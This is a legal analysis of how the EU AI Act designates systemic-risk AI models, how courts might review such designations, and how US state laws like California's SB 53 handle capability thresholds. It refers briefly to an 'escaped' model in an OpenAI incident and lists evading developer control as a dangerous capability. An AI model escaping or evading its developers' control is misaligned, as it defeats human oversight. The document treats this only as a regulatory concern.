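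The guidelines could also help the Commission because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the escaped version came from the same run as a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market, so the test didn't take place before release. The exemption would be easier to defend for a model from a new pre-training run. This might be an odd result, since a small update to an existing product could carry more duties during testing than a new and more capable model. The guidelines aren't binding, though, so a court could define a model more narrowly.

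*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the Act. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident and disclosed it publicly. If the Act doesn't cover internal models, the Commission might learn about a dangerous one only when it harms somebody outside the company, unless the company discloses it.

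A company planning a very large model for internal use therefore can't be sure whether it has to notify the Commission. Sending a compute estimate would cost very little and would protect the company from a fine for failing to notify. But it might also weaken the company's position if it later argued that the Act's other duties, which are much more expensive to meet, didn't apply to the model.

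## The Commission's power to designate a model on its own initiative

The European Commission can place a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class without waiting for the developer to notify it, even if training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This power is the AI Act's main way of dealing with a very capable model that stays under the compute threshold. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used it.

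### Equivalent capabilities or equivalent impact

Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities in Article 51(1)(a). Under Article 52(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Either way, it must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII.

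The words "or an impact" suggest that a widely used model could qualify even if it is well behind the best ones. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as the Commission allows developers above the compute threshold to do. The Commission's reading of Article 51(1)(b) would probably be better, because the developer's would make "or an impact" redundant.

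The power covers only general-purpose models, but the Commission can use it on a model that it previously exempted at the developer's request.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account":

| Criterion | What it mainly measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Input | None |
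| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Input | None |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Input | None |
| (d) Types of input and output | Capability | None |
| (e) Benchmarks and other evaluations | Capability | None |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | Market reach | High impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Market reach | None |

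**Parameters, data and compute.** The first three criteria largely repeat the compute threshold. Training compute depends mostly on the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a model far below 10²⁵ operations will usually score low on all three. The exception is data quality, since good data can make a small model unusually capable, but the only data measure suggested in the Annex is the number of tokens, which doesn't capture quality. Criterion (c) also lets the Commission use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training, which could help if a developer's compute figure is missing or doubtful.

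Criterion (d) concerns a model's types of input and output, such as text to text or text to image. It also mentions biological sequences, which is the closest the Annex comes to naming a particular danger. A general chatbot that could also read and write gene sequences might therefore deserve more scrutiny. The criterion refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each type of model, but the Act doesn't set any.

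Criterion (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, is the closest in the list to a capability test. It covers how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. In an FAQ on AI agents, the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Weighing these factors would let the Commission respond to abilities that a model gains after training, which a compute count misses. It also makes the designation depend partly on the product, since the same model can have powerful tools in one product and none in another.

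**Business users.** Under criterion (f), the Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The presumption covers only reach, and the Commission must still consider the other criteria before it designates the model. "Made available to" seems to include businesses that can use the model but don't, so a large cloud company might reach 10,000 as soon as it adds a minor model to its catalogue.

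**End-users.** Criterion (g) gives no number at all, and doesn't specify whether the users have to be in the EU.

The Annex doesn't rank the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty by turning systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, which seems fair for this part of the Act.

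Suppose a company trains a dense model with 40 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a stronger model. Training takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a fifth of the threshold. The model writes code nearly as well as the leading models, can work unattended for hours, and has 12,000 registered business users in the EU. Its size and compute count against designation, while its abilities and reach count in favour. The Commission could justify either designating the model or not designating it under the text of the Annex.

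If the company instead published the weights for anyone to download, it might have no registered users. The model would then look much less significant under the last two criteria, although more people might be using it.

One argument for this flexibility is that, without a set formula, developers can't design a model to fall just short of qualifying. Another is that the Commission can respond to abilities that nobody foresaw. The Commission could give developers more warning by specifying the criteria further in a delegated act.

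### Warnings from the scientific panel

The European Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. It recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help with this, by warning the AI Office about systemic risks and advising it on classifying models.

The panel's formal warning is called a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, reproduced on RGPD's *Article 90* page, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons. Under the implementing rules, published on the EU legislation website Springlex (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

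An alert doesn't change a model's status. The Commission informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may then investigate or take no further action.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a starting point for designation. It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, even though these bear more directly on whether the model belongs in the class. The omission may be a drafting slip, and it probably makes little difference because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

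The system is also very new. The panel couldn't issue alerts before August 2, 2026, when the provision took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Can the AI Office test a model first?

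Since the same date, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself, under the procedure described on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. After consulting the Board, the Office can demand access to a model through an API (the interface that other software uses to run the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. The demand must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the testing.

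But Article 92 allows these evaluations on only two grounds, and neither fits a model whose status is still in question very well:

- The AI Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. But a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks wouldn't reveal much about its documentation.
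- The AI Office can investigate EU-level systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Read literally, this requires the model to be in the class already.

A qualified alert may provide a way around this, because Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including evaluations, to assess the matter the panel raised. An alert could therefore matter more for getting access to a model than for designating it.

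The AI Office can also test a publicly available model as an ordinary customer, which would be enough for many benchmarks. This would be less useful for measuring the model's full capabilities, because customers usually can't remove a developer's safeguards or retrain the model freely.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its first tool, with formal powers such as evaluations available if those discussions fall short. This approach suits large companies that are already in regular contact with the AI Office, but a small developer that has never had to notify the Commission may not have that contact.

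Staffing is another constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that 38 people worked in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole Office. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised a New York Times article that put the safety unit at about 40. The figures of 36, 38 and about 40 are probably counts of the same unit.

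The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on model testing, and has sought outside contractors to help evaluate AI agents.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies developing the most capable models. This is sensible advice for reducing overall risk, but it would leave little time to look for capable models from small, unfamiliar developers. Those models are the most likely to need a designation, since the largest companies' best models will usually exceed the compute threshold.

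### When a designated model's duties begin

The Commission can also designate a model because its developer should have notified it and didn't. This has different consequences from a designation under Annex XIII:

| | Equivalent capabilities or impact | Failure to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(4) | Article 52(1) |
| What the Commission must find | Equivalence, using Annex XIII | The model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the developer broke its duty to notify |
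| When duties begin | When the Commission informs the developer of its decision | When the model met the condition |
| Possible fine for not notifying | No | Yes |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Yes, after six months | No |

The different starting dates are fair in the clear cases. A company shouldn't gain a year without duties by telling nobody that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while a company that stayed well below the threshold had no reason to expect duties.

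The rules are less clear for a model that matches the best ones with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), but its developer had no duty to notify. The Commission's guidelines reserve Article 52(1) for developers that broke that duty, which suggests that this model would be designated under Article 52(4), with obligations starting at a future date. However, Recital 113 also refers to designating a model whose status "previously had either not been known" or gone unreported (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*). If the Commission took that broader view, the developer could have been subject to obligations for months without any official test by which it could have known.

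Article 52(4) would be fairer to such a company, but the duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it still begin as soon as the Commission informs the company of the designation. The guidelines provide no transition period.

### Asking for a reassessment

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. The Commission must take each request into account, but it doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and upholds the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months from that decision before asking again.

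The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The most obvious reason is that other models have improved, because the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a rising standard. A developer whose designated model is no longer close to the most capable models would have a good case, at least if the Commission had designated it for its capabilities and not its reach. Six months is a long time in this market, so a developer might reasonably replace the model instead.

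The procedure is much less useful for correcting a mistake. If the Commission misread the benchmark results when it designated the model, the error doesn't count as a new reason, and the developer would have to challenge the designation in court.

### No public list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list should cover all such models, including those that developers have notified, so it should exist even if the Commission never designates a model itself.

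The Act sets no deadline for publishing a list of models, and the Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026. Its page on Article 52 and the AI Act Service Desk's page on Article 51 link to the guidelines but not to any list. The Commission's August notice about enforcement doesn't mention a designated model either.

Confidentiality may explain part of the delay. Developers have to notify the Commission before they finish training, so a complete list could reveal products they haven't announced. That is a good reason to leave out unreleased models, but a weak reason to withhold the names of models already on sale. A partial list would still let researchers and business customers point out a model that seemed to be missing.

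The Commission's early enforcement has focused on other matters. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry into OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. That decision applies to ChatGPT as an online service and doesn't place the models behind it in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

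## How courts would review a contested designation

No court appears to have ruled on a designation under the AI Act by early December 2026, and there was no public sign that the Commission had made one. The best guide to how EU judges would review one is a group of judgments about large online platforms. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers" for services such as a social network or a browser. The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can try to rebut that presumption, much as a developer can under the AI Act. The main difference is that the AI Act's presumption is based on training compute instead of user numbers.

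### Which decisions a developer can challenge

A company that objects to a Commission decision can bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court hears the case first and must receive the action within two months of the company learning of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. An appeal to the Court of Justice has the same deadline and is limited to points of law, according to the General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on a case brought by Meta. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, seems to have used all the time it had to bring its action. The Commission designated the company on September 5, 2023, and ByteDance asked the court for a fast-track procedure on November 16.

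A developer also needs a decision to challenge. A model enters the AI Act's systemic-risk class automatically when it has high-impact capabilities, so if its developer notifies the Commission without objecting, the Commission may never issue a decision. A developer that thinks its model doesn't belong in the class should therefore argue this in the notification. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can challenge the rejection in court.

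This route is limited because EU courts generally review only acts that change someone's legal position. The General Court's *Apple Inc v European Commission* (2026) recounts that the Commission classified iMessage as a type of service that the DMA covers, but decided not to designate Apple for it. The court held Apple's challenges relating to iMessage inadmissible, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026). Similarly, a developer probably couldn't sue over a warning from the scientific panel or a bad result in an AI Office test, and would have to wait for a decision that relied on it.

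A developer could also ignore the classification and raise its objections if the Commission fined it. This is risky because the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so the judges could increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

### Can anyone challenge an exemption?

A developer that wins an exemption has no reason to challenge it, so someone else would have to go to court if the Commission had made a mistake. Member states and EU institutions can do this without showing that the decision affects them. Companies and individuals usually have to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns them "directly and individually", which is a difficult test to meet.

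The Commission accepted Microsoft's argument that its Edge browser wasn't an important gateway, although Edge exceeded the DMA's thresholds. Opera Norway, which makes the Opera browser, challenged that decision. The General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the September 2026 judgment, reports that Opera had standing but lost on every point of substance.

A rival AI developer could cite this case if the Commission exempted a competitor's model. However, the DMA is meant to keep markets open to competitors, while the systemic-risk rules are meant to protect the public, so a court might decide that a rival developer isn't individually concerned. A safety organisation would probably find it even harder to sue, because EU courts rarely let a group sue on behalf of the general public. Anyone who wanted to sue would also have to find out about the exemption, and the Commission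 has published no list of models in the class.

### Duties continue during the case

Suing the Commission doesn't suspend its decision. A company can ask for interim relief, but it has to show that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court also weighs the company's interests against the public's. Because companies can usually recover financial losses later, the cost of evaluating and securing a model would rarely count as irreparable harm. A company would have a better argument if it had to disclose confidential information, which it couldn't make secret again.

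Even that argument may fail. The court refused ByteDance's request for a suspension on February 9, 2024. In September 2023, the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its store, which Amazon said would expose confidential information. The duty came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024, finding that the public interest in applying the law outweighed Amazon's interests. That reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a law meant to prevent large-scale accidents and attacks.

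ByteDance got a fast-track trial. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation* explains that the court considered the legal issues novel and complex, and took into account the alleged harm to ByteDance's business and the need for legal certainty. The first AI Act case could qualify for the same reasons. ByteDance received its judgment eight months after requesting the fast-track procedure. Meta, which the Commission designated on the same day, waited until June 2026. If the Commission updated a benchmark threshold every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, the threshold could change five times during a case as long as Meta's.

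A case could continue even if the developer had since replaced its model or the Commission had removed it from the class. In April 2025 the Commission repealed Meta's designation for Marketplace, its classified advertising service, because too few businesses still used it. The General Court still ruled on the original designation in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026). A repeal applies only from its own date, while an annulment treats the designation as never having had effect. The difference mattered because Meta had to comply for more than a year before the repeal. The ruling could also support a claim for damages and stop the Commission from repeating its mistake.

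Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation. The AI Act has no such period, so a developer could have to meet its new duties before a judge had read its application.

### How much evidence it takes to rebut a presumption

ByteDance didn't dispute that it exceeded the DMA's thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. But the company argued that it didn't have a significant impact on the EU market, partly because its turnover there was low. The DMA presumes such an impact if a company has either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a global market value of €75 billion. ByteDance met only the market-value threshold, and it argued that this value came mainly from its business in China.

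The General Court's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) gives the most useful guidance so far on rebutting a numerical presumption. The judges held that ByteDance's failure to meet the turnover threshold wasn't enough by itself to rebut the presumption, because otherwise a company would have to meet both thresholds before the presumption had any effect. But the low turnover could count alongside other evidence.

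ByteDance also argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a full market investigation. The court disagreed, holding that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its evidence calls the presumption into question. The company doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively, however, and can use non-numerical evidence if it relates directly to what the thresholds are supposed to show. The judges pointed out that a company could never rebut a presumption if it could cite only the numbers behind it.

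This last point should help AI developers. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations will always be above the compute threshold, so its developer can rebut the presumption only with other evidence, such as benchmark results or an explanation of why training went badly.

The AI Act and the DMA both let a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception, and the European Commission's AI guidelines describe the burden of proof in almost the same words as the DMA's recitals. But the DMA itself requires the arguments to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, whereas for AI that requirement comes only from the guidelines. The General Court relied on the words "manifestly" and "exceptionally" when it set its high standard. An AI developer could therefore argue that the Commission has added a requirement that the legislators left out.

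I think this argument would be weaker than it looks, because the Commission could reply that Article 52 requires a developer to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk.

Under the DMA, a company that calls the presumption into question gets a market investigation, during which it can complete its case. The AI Act has no such stage, so a developer has to prove its whole case at once.

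ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held a hearing in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On October 15, Advocate General Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal, but the court doesn't have to follow that advice. There was no public sign of a judgment by early December.

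Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard. For Biondi, this means a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and have no easily identifiable weaknesses. If a company presents such arguments, Biondi thinks the Commission must open an investigation, even though the DMA uses the word "may". Schrepel criticises the standard's origins. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the ByteDance judgment.

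Biondi would also require a company to submit all its evidence against the presumption with its notification. This would be much harder on an AI developer than on a platform, which already knows how many users it has. A developer that notifies the Commission before training has only forecasts. If the court adopted Biondi's rule and applied it to the AI Act, the developer might be unable to rely in court on the finished model's results, even if they showed that the model performed poorly.

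Microsoft's success with Edge shows that a company can still rebut a presumption. The General Court agreed that the Commission could consider both how little people used Edge compared with other browsers and the fact that it runs on Blink, a browser engine that limits Microsoft's control over parts of the service. Being preinstalled on Windows computers didn't make Edge important enough to designate. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the usage figures would be benchmark results showing that it was well behind its competitors.

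### How closely judges would check a capability finding

EU courts decide for themselves what a law means, but they give the Commission more discretion on complex technical questions. On those questions, they look for a "manifest error", roughly a mistake that makes the conclusion implausible. Even then, judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion.

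If a designation relied on Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed capability score, a court would decide for itself whether "most advanced" refers to a fixed or a rising level of capability. It would probably leave the choice between two respectable benchmarks to the Commission. But it might well overturn a decision based on a failed test like their run of DeepSeek-R1, because judges don't need AI expertise to see that a model ran out of room to answer.

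The choice of reference model would be a harder case, because it largely determines how many models qualify. A court would probably accept either GPT-4o or o1-preview if the Commission explained its choice, but might reject either one without an explanation.

Meta won its Marketplace case largely because the Commission explained its decision poorly. The Commission had to establish that businesses used the service, but Meta didn't officially identify them, so the Commission counted anyone who posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% of them in the same category. Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users a year from 2020 to 2022 by this measure. On July 31, 2023, Meta limited users to 20 listings per category a month, so nobody could meet the Commission's measure any longer.

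The Commission designated Marketplace five weeks later. It described the limits as a future change, although Meta had told it that they were already in force. It also said that people who stayed within the limits "could still be considered business users". The General Court called this reasoning "vague and hypothetical" and annulled the designation. Businesses may still have been using Marketplace, but the Commission had not explained how it knew.

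The same could happen with a benchmark. Suppose the Commission sets the threshold at a score of 0.99, and a developer retrains its model before the decision so that its score falls from 1.11 to 0.94. The Commission may suspect that the model is as capable as before and has only become worse at the benchmark. Unchanged capability would be a legitimate reason to designate the model, but the Commission would need evidence about this particular model, such as its results on other tests.

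The judges also held that the Commission had to consider the facts on the date of its decision, unless the law specified another period. But the Commission's AI guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". If a developer notified the Commission in March, competitors released much better models in May, and the Commission decided in June, the developer could argue that the Commission had to take the new models into account. The AI Act sets no date for the comparison, so this argument seems reasonable.

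A court will overturn a decision only if the error could have changed the outcome, so a developer that discredited one of ten benchmarks might still lose. Meta also complained that the Commission had added new evidence to its final decision on Messenger, its chat service. The court rejected this complaint because Meta had already been able to comment on the issues and the new material only supplemented other evidence. An extra benchmark result in a final decision might be acceptable for the same reason, but a new theory about why the model was dangerous probably wouldn't be.

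A company that contests its designation can lose because it lacks the data to prove its point, as Zalando did under the DSA. Zalando, an online fashion store, sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. It argued that only people who saw other companies' goods should count toward the threshold of 45 million monthly users, which would have put it at about 31 million users instead of 83 million. In *Zalando v Commission* (T-348/23), the General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count everyone, because Zalando couldn't separate those users from the rest. Zalando said it would appeal, and it was still on the list of designated companies described in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, October 2026).

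An AI developer might claim that some of its computation went to experiments that don't count toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If it had kept no separate records of those experiments, a court would probably let the Commission use the total.

### Challenging the threshold or the method

A developer might accept that its model is above the threshold but argue that the threshold itself is unlawful. It could make this argument when challenging a decision about its own model. In *Amazon v Commission* (T-367/23), Amazon similarly argued that the DSA's user threshold violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business, because online stores don't pose systemic risks. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It held that legislators had broad discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large stores posed such risks, for instance by spreading illegal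 products. Amazon said it would appeal.

If that ruling stands, a court is unlikely to strike down the AI Act's compute threshold just because compute is a crude measure of capability. The threshold is also easier to defend in one respect, because a developer can rebut the presumption it creates, while Amazon had no equivalent way to show that its store was harmless.

Meta and TikTok had more success with an argument about procedure. The DSA charges very large platforms a supervision fee that depends partly on how many users they have. The Commission set out its method for counting users in the same decisions that set each company's fee. In September 2025 (T-55/24 and T-58/24), the General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of the fee and the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The court didn't find the method itself wrong, and it kept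 the fees in place for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

This could be the most useful precedent for a developer whose model is below the compute threshold. The AI Act also leaves benchmarks and indicators to delegated acts. If the Commission instead wrote a scoring formula into its guidelines and applied it to every model, a developer could object that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission would have a better defence if it weighed the evidence about one model against the criteria in Annex XIII, because those are already in the Act.

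### Review in the United States

Congress hasn't passed a law that lets an agency designate AI models by capability. If it passed one, a developer could normally challenge a designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a rational explanation for its choice. A decision fails this test if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. Meta's argument about Marketplace would probably do well under this test too.

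American judges are also reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of what a terrorist could do with an AI model would be a good example.

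In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, although they can still find an agency's view persuasive.

Suppose Congress regulates any model that "substantially" helps non-experts make biological weapons. The responsible agency interprets "substantially" to mean raising their success rate in a laboratory exercise by at least 20 percentage points. Its tests show that one model raises the rate from 10% to 35%.

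Before *Loper Bright*, a court would probably have accepted 20 points as a reasonable reading of "substantially". It would now ask whether that was the best reading, and could decide that the law required a much larger effect. But it would still defer to the agency on the test results, because *Loper Bright* didn't change how courts review findings of fact. A developer would therefore often have a better chance of winning by challenging the agency's definition of "substantially" than by disputing its test results.

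Congress can limit this problem by expressly giving the agency the decision. If the law covered models with capabilities "that the Secretary determines" to be dangerous, the court would check whether the Secretary had stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned properly, but wouldn't choose the threshold itself. However, developers would learn less about the threshold from reading the law.

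*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can update a definition faster than Congress can, but that the agency's definition can't override what Congress wrote and is open to legal challenges that wouldn't work against a statute. A detailed capability test probably belongs in a regulation because benchmarks go out of date quickly, but each update would give developers another chance to sue.

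An agency that relied on an old, general law would be more likely to lose in court. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of great economic or political significance. The Defense Production Act was a fairly good basis for the Commerce Department's survey of AI developers, but it would have been a much weaker basis for licensing models.

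Outsiders would also find it harder to challenge a failure to designate in the United States than Opera did in the EU. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A plaintiff must also show a concrete injury of its own, and a general fear that an unregulated model is dangerous wouldn't normally be enough.

A company designated under President Trump's 2026 order on cyber capabilities might struggle to get a court to hear its challenge. Courts usually review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. Because the order's access scheme is voluntary, the government could argue that the "covered frontier model" label has no legal consequences. Even if a court heard the case, the company would find it hard to contest a result on a classified benchmark.

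Anthropic's litigation over the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk offers little guidance here. That dispute arose from a disagreement about how the military could use Anthropic's models and did not depend on whether any model had crossed a capability threshold.

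## Developers' own capability ratings in California, New York, Illinois and the EU Code of Practice

California, New York and Illinois largely leave capability ratings to developers, which spares the states from having to defend ratings of their own in court. Their laws select developers by training compute and revenue, then require the largest ones to publish their own capability thresholds and act on them. The EU's code of practice sets much the same expectation for companies whose models are already in the systemic-risk class.

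Under this design, a model's capabilities determine what a company already covered by the law has promised to do, not whether the law applies.

### How "dangerous capabilities" entered SB 53 and left it

As amended on July 8, 2025, SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required large developers to describe their tests and safeguards but not their thresholds. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) found this insufficient. It cited two disclosures, both based on thresholds the companies had set themselves. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The committee argued that if developers had to publish such thresholds, outside experts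 could test models against them and check the companies' reports.

Wiener agreed to amendments that would have made developers publish their thresholds, how they would test for them and what they would do when a model reached one. The amended bill listed four dangerous capabilities:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conducting or assisting in a cyberattack
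- committing serious crimes with limited human intervention
- evading the control of its developer or user

A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days of a model first reaching one of its thresholds. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked each year whether developers followed their own protocols.

Two months later, legislators had dropped most of this to address opponents' concerns. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". They had also removed the duty to report a first crossing.

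Merging the definitions made the law much narrower. Almost any model that is good at programming can "assist in a cyberattack", so the July wording could have covered abilities that few people would consider catastrophic. The final law covers only the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage results.

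### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

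Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and has $300 million in revenue. It must report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't have to set capability thresholds. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it will have to set them from January 2028, even if the model hasn't changed. A company that builds an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has none of these duties. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require further legislation.

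Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects, including how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold, names no test and doesn't require the state to approve the developer's choices. Companies already had voluntary policies, but the law adds a duty to "comply with" the framework, and the Attorney General can enforce that duty.

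Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices with a laboratory exercise that 10% of them complete without AI. The first company has promised extra safeguards for any model that raises the success rate to at least 20%, and the second for any model that raises it to at least 40%. Both models raise it to 30%. If both companies release their models without the safeguards, only the first breaks the law. A more cautious promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives every company a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely.

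A company can also change its threshold without anyone's agreement, but it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The text doesn't clearly prevent the first company from raising its threshold to 40%, releasing the model the next day and publishing the change three weeks later. The company would probably attract criticism. The law bans materially misleading justifications, though it excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

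Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. For models they use internally, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state might therefore learn that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold, but possibly months later and without the public knowing.

Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two considerations favour a compute trigger over a capability-based one. The department can only advise the Legislature, whereas the July version of the bill would have let the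 Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with legislators to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law.

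Illinois followed on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits. Except for the dates, the Illinois terms in the table come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the signed act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
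| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Developers that need thresholds | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

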